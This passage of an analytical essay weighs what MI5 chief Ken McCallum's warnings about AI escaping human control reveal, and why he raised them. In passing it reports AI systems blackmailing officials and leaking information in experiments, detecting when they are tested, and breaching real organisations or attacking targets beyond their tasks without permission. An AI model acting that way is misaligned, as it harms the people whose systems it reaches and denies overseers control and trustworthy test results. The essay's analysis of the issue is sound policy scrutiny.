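The same arithmetic applies when a chief leaves a topic out. If McCallum had not mentioned autonomous AI in his 2025 speech, the outsider would have been left with the other 690 of the 1,000 cases. In 50 of these the services see a serious near-term threat, in 300 they have an exploratory concern, and in 340 they have done no formal work. The probability that they see a serious near-term threat would have fallen from 10 per cent to about 7, and the probability that they have done no formal work would have risen from 40 per cent to about 49.

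A chief's silence about AI risk should only slightly lower an outsider's estimate of how likely the service is to believe in the danger. Silence is strong evidence only when the speaker would almost certainly have mentioned the danger if they believed in it. A chief who believed in it might well leave it out, since they have well under an hour to address several audiences and must choose among many subjects.

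Secrecy weakens the inference further and can even reverse it, because it is most likely to keep a chief quiet when the services know something specific. Suppose that, for this reason, McCallum would have had only a 20 per cent chance of including his sentence if the services had seen a serious threat, with the other figures unchanged. Leaving it out would then have raised the probability of a serious threat slightly, from 10 to about 11 per cent, and giving the warning, as he did, would have lowered it to about 7 per cent.

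Nobody outside the services knows whether 20 or 50 per cent is nearer the truth. MI5 might have reasons to speak about a serious danger while withholding the details, as its chiefs do with terrorism. But the two versions of the example support opposite conclusions, so outsiders should treat the lack of a warning as almost no evidence of how serious the services think the danger is.

The silence of the other two chiefs should likewise change an outsider's estimate only slightly. Suppose that a GCHQ Director who was worried about loss of control would have had only a 20 per cent chance of saying so prominently in public, since AISI and MI5 already speak on the subject, and that an unworried one would have had a 2 per cent chance. An outsider who began by thinking the Director equally likely to be worried or not would, after hearing nothing, put the chance that the Director was worried at about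 45 per cent.

An American intelligence report from March 2026 is a real example of omission. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, publishes their joint view of threats each year. The newsletter *Signals to Watch* (safehousebriefing, 2026) noted that the 2025 edition covered Russian attempts to shape American politics and China's growing ability to do the same, while the 2026 edition left out foreign election interference. The Finnish article *USA:n tiedustelun uhka-arvio nostaa tekoälyn suurimmaksi uhaksi* (Verkkouutiset, 2026) adds that AI's part in such interference, prominent in the 2024 report, had almost disappeared.

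This omission is more informative than a gap in one of McCallum's speeches, because the agencies had raised the subject in previous years and would have been expected to do so again. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) concentrates on threats "primarily during the next year", but that doesn't explain the omission, because congressional elections were due that November. Something had probably changed, but it may have been the agencies' judgement of the threat or somebody's decision about what to publish. The newsletter's writer chose the second explanation, reasoning that Russia still had the ability and the wish to interfere. That is reasonable, but it depends on the writer's existing beliefs about Russia, since the omission is consistent with both explanations.

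Readers also have to check that the speaker left out the subject and not just a word. Farah Pandith noted in a Council on Foreign Relations commentary that McCallum's 2026 speech did not contain the word "hate", although hate crimes in England and Wales had risen by 7 per cent in a year. Yet he had asked his listeners to think of "your local synagogue or mosque having to install enhanced security measures". Pandith's criticism of his emphasis is fair, but the missing word is almost no evidence of what MI5 thinks. A search of the same speech for "autonomous" would also find nothing, because that year McCallum called the risk from autonomous AI the alignment problem.

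An explicit statement that something has not happened is much better evidence than silence. McCallum said in 2026 that AI's potential to change the stakes on bioweapons was "not yet realised", which would have misled the public if MI5 had known of a case. He made no such statement about AI systems escaping human control. The phrase "potential risks" comes close, but it does not rule out small incidents that did no harm.

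### From a speech to secret evidence

People who take McCallum's warnings as proof of secret knowledge are relying on an argument like this:

1. The head of MI5 warned that AI systems may escape human control.
2. Officials cleared his speech.
3. He sees secret intelligence.
4. Therefore the services hold secret evidence that AI systems may escape human control.

The first premise is true if "warned" is meant mildly. The second is almost certainly true of the script, but clearance does not test the evidence behind a sentence. If anything, clearance counts slightly against the conclusion, because a passage based on a sensitive source would be less likely to be cleared than one based on published research.

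The third premise is also true, but it is about secret intelligence in general. A chief who reads secret reports on Iranian plots every week may not have read any about an AI system escaping from a laboratory.

The argument's conclusion depends on a further premise, that McCallum would not have said this without secret evidence for it. That premise is false, because his 2026 remark that human history offers no experience of a smarter actor needed no secret evidence. Officials presumably cleared that remark too, and he still had access to secret intelligence when he made it.

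Omand described the general form of this mistake. He borrowed a distinction between secrets and mysteries from R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence in the Second World War. A secret is something that somebody knows and a spy could in principle find out. A mystery is something nobody yet knows, such as what a dictator will do in circumstances that have not arisen. Omand said the danger with mysteries is that people will take speculative judgements "as resting on more intelligence than they actually are".

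Whether a future AI system will escape human control is mostly a mystery in this sense, because no foreign government has the answer. Some relevant secrets do exist, such as an accident that a foreign laboratory has covered up or a company's unpublished test result, and the services may have learned some of them. But McCallum did not need them to say what he said, because AISI, the government's scientific advisers and many academics had discussed the danger openly by the time he spoke in 2025. More was public by October 2026. On the day of his second warning, according to Constantin, OpenAI told MPs that further incidents involving rogue AI might come to light.

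Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the services held secret evidence of this kind in 2025. If McCallum had a 40 per cent chance of giving his warning when they held such evidence and a 30 per cent chance when they did not, the outsider's estimate should rise to about 13 per cent. The rise is small because open sources could have prompted the warning almost as easily as secret evidence.

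The argument works much better for some of McCallum's other claims. Unless he or his staff made them up, his 2025 count of Iranian plots and his 2026 statement that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI almost certainly came from secret work. Any facts in his remarks about AI systems themselves, by contrast, were ones an attentive member of the public could have known.

A more modest argument does go through:

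1. McCallum raised the risk from AI systems themselves in two prepared speeches, a year apart.
2. In the second, he said it was getting serious attention "including in MI5". His own staff would know if that were untrue, and the ISC could ask about it.
3. By then MI5 had founded a centre to assess AI threats.
4. So by October 2026 some people in MI5 were probably working on the subject, and their chief thought it important enough to tell the public.

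The argument's second premise is its weakest, because the chiefs' claims about their own services have held up worse than their claims about adversaries. But MI5's false evidence in the Beth case concealed a breach of policy, and it is hard to see what the service would be concealing here. The conclusion would also hold if the chiefs exaggerated somewhat, since two or three analysts would be enough to make it true.

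The modest argument doesn't show what those people were reading. CNA quotes McCallum as saying that AITAC would produce "all-source assessments", but such an assessment of loss of control could still draw almost entirely on published research, if that was the best information available.

### Two objections

Some readers will think this gives too little weight to McCallum's reputation. He has spent thirty years judging threats, and they would argue that he would not have risked his credibility on something so easy to mock unless he had seen evidence that the public had not. He encouraged this inference in 2026 by saying that he was hard to alarm.

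The prospect of ridicule does make it less likely that he raised the subject on a whim. Suppose it lowers the chance that he would have said the 2025 sentence if the services had done no formal work from 15 per cent to 5. The probability that they had done nothing, based on the speech alone, then falls from about 19 per cent to about 7. But the probability of a serious near-term threat rises only from 16 per cent to about 19, because a careful chief checks that a subject is respectable before he mentions it in public, and he could have done so with AISI or the published research.

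McCallum also risked less than the objection implies, since a quiet year could not prove him wrong. Omand explained why an official in this position may prefer to warn. If he predicts an upheaval that does not come, he can find plausible reasons afterwards, but if he fails to predict one that does, people will accuse him of an intelligence failure. Omand thought that analysts knew about this temptation and sometimes overcorrected, and that the Joint Intelligence Committee had more often underestimated than overestimated how fast foreign regimes would change. The incentive to warn does not prove that McCallum was exaggerating, but it made warning the safer course whether or not MI5 held anything secret, so his warning is weaker evidence of what MI5 knew.

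He also did not promise to hold his speeches to any special standard of proof. Immediately after the AI passage in his 2025 speech, he accepted that secrecy places "an additional duty" on MI5 to meet the highest standards in what it tells the courts.

The opposite objection is that these speeches are pure public relations and an outsider should learn nothing from them. Adler made a similar complaint in comparing the 2026 speech to a film script. If McCallum would have said the same words whatever his service thought, those words are equally likely under every hypothesis, and the outsider's estimate should not change.

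The table includes that case in the row where the 2025 sentence was equally likely under all three views. The final probabilities there are 26, 66 and 8 per cent, close to the original 32, 65 and 3, because the founding of AITAC accounts for most of the update. A sceptic would also have to show that the centre was only for display. That is possible, since MI5 has not published the centre's size or budget, but staff who write assessments cost more than a paragraph in a speech.

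The objection is also too sweeping about the speeches. A wish for publicity explains why MI5 holds an annual event, but not which subjects the chief picks or how serious he says they are. In his first address, in 2020, McCallum announced that MI5 had taken the lead on right-wing terrorism that April, after a handover that began in 2017. He said this threat was "not, today, on the same scale" as Islamist terrorism, though it was growing. A speaker interested only in attention would have left out the comparison. It gave listeners a rough ranking of the two threats, and the handover showed that MI5 had moved people and responsibility to match.

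He has not met that standard when discussing AI systems themselves. The new centre is a change in the organisation, but he has not said how the danger of AI escaping human control compares with terrorism, hostile states or even the misuse of AI. If he does so in a later update, the calculation in this section can use that comparison as well as the fact that he raised the subject.

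## Competing explanations of the move towards autonomous-system risk

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, added loss of control over AI to his annual speech in October 2025. A year later he spoke of it more firmly, as something MI5 was already taking seriously. A good explanation has to account for the timing of both speeches, and should also explain why he raised the subject before the head of GCHQ, the more technical service.

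Six explanations are worth testing. McCallum may have become concerned because of secret intelligence, public evidence or his own interest in the subject. He may have chosen to speak about it because MI5 stood to gain a role or money, because government policy favoured it, or because allied services were doing the same. Several of these may be true, since his reasons for speaking could differ from his reasons for concern.

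### What the public could know before each speech

The government had acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI since 2023, but most of the striking evidence came later. In January 2025 an international group of scientists published the *International AI Safety Report*, which the countries at the Bletchley summit had commissioned. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, the report described two routes to loss of control. On the passive route, people stop supervising a system properly because its decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, or because competition pushes them to automate too much. On the active route, the system undermines supervision, either because somebody designed it to or because its aims differ from its makers'. The report found that some systems had begun to show "rudimentary versions" of the abilities needed to undermine supervision.

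In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which tests the separate skills a system would need to copy itself to other computers. The best models managed many of the tasks, but AISI's researchers concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of copying itself. In June the AI company Anthropic released an experiment that placed models from several developers in an invented company and gave them harmless business goals. Under pressure, some of the models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information or disobeyed commands. RAND's report on preparing for loss of control followed in July. The *International AI Safety Report* was updated in the first half of October, when experts still agreed that AI systems could not undermine human control.

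AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* between McCallum's two warnings. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, warned that models had become more likely to detect when they were being tested, which makes the tests harder to trust.

Until July 2026 the evidence had come from tests and simulations. That month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites.

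In these incidents, AI systems acted without the permission of the people whose computers they reached. None was a full loss of control, since the companies stopped their agents once they understood what was happening. In Anthropic's case, whoever set up the tests was partly at fault.

AISI added its own result on 28 September. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's newest model attacked simulated targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. The institute ran these tests with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, so the figures do not apply to the product customers use.

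MPs questioned AI companies on 13 October, the day of McCallum's second warning. Constantin reports that when OpenAI's representative was asked about rogue AI, he or she replied, "I cannot assure the committee." The hearing came too late to influence a prepared speech, but it shows how widely Westminster was discussing the subject that week.

### Public evidence

The best argument that public evidence explains the move is that the dates fit. When McCallum gave his October 2024 update, the experiments on blackmail and self-copying had not yet appeared, and he did not make loss of control a subject. He raised it after they appeared. In 2026, after real incidents, he dropped the disclaimers about hype and Hollywood, as one would expect if he no longer feared ridicule.

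McCallum's vocabulary was also already public. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, argued for rules on the most powerful models. It listed four dangers: new biological or chemical weapons, disinformation tailored to individuals, cyber attacks, and models that evade human control by deception. McCallum's AI passage in 2026 covered all four and added terrorists' reconnaissance and drones. This does not show that he or his staff had read the paper, since hundreds of others had repeated its list by then.

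Others at the time thought he was following the scientists. In the House of Lords debate that Westminster Brief reproduces, a peer said the warning "only follows on" from those of Nobel Prize winners and the heads of AI companies.

The 2026 speech fits the public-evidence explanation less well than its date suggests. If public evidence had been driving the passage, that summer's events should have made it longer and more concrete. But the part about AI systems themselves stayed about the same length, and none of the sentences that journalists quoted mentions an incident. McCallum could have used those events to illustrate his point, but he spoke about human history instead. He may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel with companies that give AISI access by agreement, or to make a point that would not become dated. Journalists may also have cut a reference to an incident. Still, the omission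 is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was simply reacting to the news.

### Secret intelligence and unpublished tests

MI5 could plausibly learn things about AI systems before the public does. It protects British companies, including some that build AI, against foreign spies, and allied services may pass on what they hear about laboratories abroad. The breaches involving autonomous systems that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 went back to April, so outsiders did not know about them for some months, although Anthropic may not have known either.

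If secret intelligence of real danger had prompted the 2025 warning, ministers would probably have acted differently and sounded less relaxed afterwards. Two months later Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, was still telling Parliament that "many experts" took loss of control seriously. According to the House of Lords Library, the science secretary, Liz Kendall, told a Commons committee on 3 December that she was considering specific areas where ministers might need to act, not "a big all-encompassing bill". Ministers could have been hiding their alarm, but they would have had to hide it in written answers, committee hearings and plans for legislation alike.

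The 2026 passage is harder to judge, because the government did become more urgent that autumn. But Andy Burnham based his "tipping point" remark in November on a letter from AISI that he published the same day. He might have had stronger secret evidence and still preferred to cite something he could publish.

A middle possibility, that AISI had briefed McCallum on unpublished results, fits the record better. AISI tests many models before release, so its staff know results that the public does not. Most of the two years of results in its December 2025 report must have existed when McCallum spoke that October, and he named AISI in the passage. If so, his warning rested on evidence that was published a few weeks later. This would explain why he raised the subject before the report came out and why he treated it as a matter for study, though there is no public record of such a briefing.

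### The chief's own interest

In the 2025 passage, McCallum gave assurances about his own caution and optimism, which supports the idea that he was behind it. He has a mathematics degree and reportedly wanted MI5 to work more closely with companies on AI when he took over in 2020. The heads of MI6 and GCHQ have not raised the subject as prominently, which fits a personal interest better than a view shared by all three services.

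Interest in AI alone doesn't explain the timing. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit put loss of control on the agenda of nearly thirty governments, McCallum spoke in California about AI and terrorism. He had an obvious opportunity to raise loss of control, but he talked about misuse. He was presumably as interested in AI then as he was two years later, so something else must have changed. The published research and AISI's work are the most likely explanations.

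If this explanation is right, the subject should fade when he leaves. That may be soon, since by October 2026 he had led MI5 for six and a half years, and his three predecessors served five, six and seven years.

### A role and a budget for MI5

Adler, who worked alongside MI5 on and off for twenty years, gives the least flattering account. He writes that the service's main mission, alongside defending the state, is to ensure its own survival "in a cutthroat public spending environment". An organisation in that position has an interest in new dangers it can claim to be dealing with.

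MI5 gained a role by housing AITAC. According to Constantin, McCallum said the centre would give government "a single version of the truth". The organisation that writes that version has more influence than those that send it material. AISI, the National Crime Agency and the NCSC gain a place as contributors, but may find it harder to press a different view on ministers. The science department's Central AI Risk Function was not among the bodies McCallum named.

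A change at AISI made this easier. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications", as the House of Lords Library records. Ministers said it would stop working on bias and freedom of speech, and would run a new criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office, the department MI5 answers to. AISI kept its research on control and alignment. The main official body working on loss of control, which had begun as a concern of scientists and the science department, thus became a security body eight months before McCallum's first warning.

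A bid for more funding is a much weaker explanation of the move. The government's Spending Review of June 2025 gave the intelligence services an extra £600 million and fixed departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028–29. McCallum first raised autonomous systems four months later, when the services had little more money to gain, and he did not ask for any in that passage.

The 2026 speech was better timed for a funding bid, since the next review was due in 2027 and a new Prime Minister had taken office. But McCallum had stronger arguments for funding than the risk from AI systems. He said that MI5's state-threat caseload had quadrupled in a decade and that it now spent more on such threats than during the Cold War. A chief looking for money would use figures like these, as McCallum did, but he gave none in the part of the speech about AI systems themselves.

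A shortage of money can also support the opposite conclusion. In *MI5 forced to ‘pare back’ counter-terrorism work due to rogue states*, a press report reposted by MCAC, an American intelligence-sharing centre, McCallum calls MI5's resources "finite" and says it has had to make "uncomfortable choices". A service already cutting back counter-terrorism has good reason not to take on speculative work unless its chief thinks the work matters.

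The order of events also counts against the strongest version of this explanation. MI5 launched AITAC before McCallum announced it, so in 2026 he was describing a role the service already had. The 2025 passage might have been a bid for that role, but he presented the subject as one MI5 shared with GCHQ and AISI. That is an odd way to bid for a role, though less odd if he expected MI5 to end up in charge.

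### Government policy

MI5's chief is unlikely to give a speech that upsets ministers unless he has to, and nothing he said about autonomous systems would have upset them. Both the Conservative and Labour governments had accepted that the risk existed. He combined concern with optimism, much as the science secretary had that February.

Ministers were not pushing the subject in 2025, however. Labour had promised binding rules on the most powerful AI models, but the government declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February and had put off legislation by June. When ministers want a chief's help on a subject, they usually have a proposal, as they did on state threats in 2021. In 2025 there was no AI bill for him to support, and he did not call for one.

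Kendall's own speech at RUSI shows that ministers preferred to stress technological sovereignty, the question of how far Britain depends on other countries for its technology. She said the choice was between a world where Britain shapes its AI future and one "where we are left at its mercy and whim". Out of context, that phrase could pass for a warning about AI escaping control, but her remedy was closer work with other middle-sized powers. If McCallum had been following the ministerial line closely, he would have talked about reliance on foreign companies.

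By late 2026 the views of ministers and MI5 were closer, but it is hard to say which had influenced the other. The three chiefs briefed the Cabinet shortly before the October speech, and Burnham announced his own measures seven weeks after it. Burnham may have been responding in part to what McCallum told him, or McCallum may have known what Burnham was planning. Adler thinks McCallum's joke that Russian trolls would be delighted by the Brexit row was the closest he had seen a head of MI5 come to rebuking a sitting Prime Minister. If he is right, McCallum was not simply saying what Downing Street wanted at the time.

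Government policy explains why he was free to speak better than it explains why he chose to, because he did not change his message when the government changed its own.

### Allied services

British chiefs have coordinated public messages with allies before. In July 2022 McCallum and the FBI director gave a joint address, which RUSI's *Terrorism is Less of an Existential Threat than Russia and China* welcomed as a rebalancing of MI5's work towards hostile states. If allies had prompted the 2025 passage, at least one allied chief should have used similar language around the same time or earlier.

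The best-known allied statements of 2025 concern other things, or people who use AI:

| Country | Date | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | February 2025 | Mike Burgess, head of the domestic security service, warned that AI would help people spread disinformation and deepfakes |
| United States | March 2025 | The agencies' joint assessment described China's ambition to lead in AI and its likely use of language models to create fake news |
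| Germany | October 2025 | The heads of the three federal services appeared in parliament, with Russia the main subject |
| Canada | November 2025 | Dan Rogers, director of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, spoke mainly about violent extremism, espionage and foreign interference |

One of these chiefs may have mentioned autonomous systems elsewhere, but no allied chief had given a widely noticed warning before McCallum's. Political pressure from Washington was for less emphasis on AI risk. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance complained of excessive concern about safety and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry.

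Of British bodies, the NCSC works most closely with allied cyber agencies, so a concern that came from allies would likely have surfaced there early. Yet in 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, was still treating AI as a tool for attackers.

In 2026 AI became more prominent in American intelligence reporting. The Finnish outlet Verkkouutiset headlined its story on that year's American assessment with the claim that AI was now the biggest threat. That claim could reflect concern about how China or criminals might use AI, and does not imply concern about systems that escape control. Any allied warnings after the July incidents might help to explain why McCallum was firmer that October, but not why he had started raising the subject a year earlier. Private pressure from an ally remains possible, although an ally that wanted the subject discussed publicly could have raised it itself.

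International influence more probably reached MI5 through scientists. Thirty countries commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, but Britain had done much to start the process, so in that sense it was leading its allies more than following them.

### Which explanations can be true together

The most likely explanation is that published research, and perhaps AISI's unpublished results, persuaded a chief already interested in AI that the danger deserved a few sentences, and that government policy let him raise it without causing trouble. MI5 then acquired a formal role in judging AI threats, which would have given him a reason to keep the subject in 2026 and treat it as ordinary business.

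Secret intelligence and money are both compatible with this but add little. Secret intelligence could have contributed in either year, though the record can be explained without it. Money may help explain why he placed AI among MI5's main tasks in 2026, but not why he chose AI's least familiar danger. The influence of allied chiefs fits the evidence worst, because his statements came before any known ones from them.

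Later events could separate the explanations further:

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public evidence | McCallum starts citing published tests and incidents | He makes the warning much stronger in a year without new evidence |
| AISI's unpublished results | AISI or the ISC confirms a briefing before October 2025 | AISI says that MI5 first asked about the subject afterwards |
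| Secret intelligence | The ISC reports a classified assessment from 2025 that used secret sources | A declassified paper turns out to rely on open research |
| The chief's own interest | His successor drops the subject while AITAC continues | The head of GCHQ gives a similar warning unprompted |
| Role and budget | MI5 seeks money or legal powers for AI in 2027 | MI5 leaves loss of control to AISI once AITAC is secure |
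| Government policy | Warnings soften when ministers lose interest | A chief keeps warning after ministers become dismissive |
| Allied services | A similar allied warning from before October 2025 comes to light | Allied chiefs take up the subject later and credit MI5 |

Some of these tests are weaker than they look. A successor to McCallum who inherits AITAC and briefings about AI might keep raising the subject because the centre exists, whatever his original reason was for raising it. A warning from GCHQ would be more useful, since its chief does not run the centre.

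### The critics and MI5's possible replies

Critics have variously called the warnings overstated, misdirected or too mild. Much of the AI-related criticism of the 2026 speech concerned misuse. Constantin reports that Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in biological security at King's College London, told the *Guardian* that the more immediate worry was well-resourced groups and states, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". She said that information was only part of the problem and that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remained big barriers. McCallum had put the emphasis almost the opposite way, telling journalists that one concern was "comparatively low sophistication actors".

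MI5 can reply that he called the danger "not yet realised" and spoke of AI spreading dangerous knowledge, and that lack of knowledge is only one of the barriers Lentzos listed. That is fair, but it does not explain why he gave bioweapons more weight than any other misuse.

His warnings about AI systems themselves face a more basic objection. The House of Lords Library cites a 2023 *Economist* article in which a group of experts argued that fears about AI's threat to human existence were overdone, and it records disagreement about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. In 2025 MI5 could have replied that he had proposed only to study the subject. In 2026 it could have pointed to that summer's incidents, which were real even if nobody lost control for long. That would have been a stronger answer than his own, which was that long experience had made him hard to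 alarm. Experience of judging human plots is some evidence of a steady temperament, but it is little help in judging how machines will behave.

Farah Pandith's complaint that McCallum undersold social media algorithms is about priorities. Her Council on Foreign Relations commentary also says governments have not done enough to understand how young people become radicalised. The algorithms are a present-day example of the kind of software McCallum described in 2025, which does harm unintentionally. They also resemble the passive route to loss of control, in which people let a system make decisions without close supervision. He could have used them to make an abstract danger familiar. MI5's best reply is that he did mention them, and that regulating social media companies is a job for ministers and regulators.

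Campaigners have the opposite complaint. The peer in the Lords debate thanked the campaign group ControlAI for help with his speech, in which he called superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at every mental task) the most pressing issue facing humanity. An opinion article on PoliticsHome, written after what it calls an "autonomous hack", argued that the government should treat the threat from superintelligence as a national security priority. It repeated McCallum's phrase about systems that evade human oversight and control but left out his hedges. Nothing public suggests that campaigners influenced McCallum's speeches, but they have used them in their own arguments.

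MI5 could reply to these campaigners that it has founded a centre to rank AI threats and should not announce the ranking before the analysts have done the work. The same reply would work for critics who think the danger is overblown, but only if the centre eventually publishes some of its judgements.
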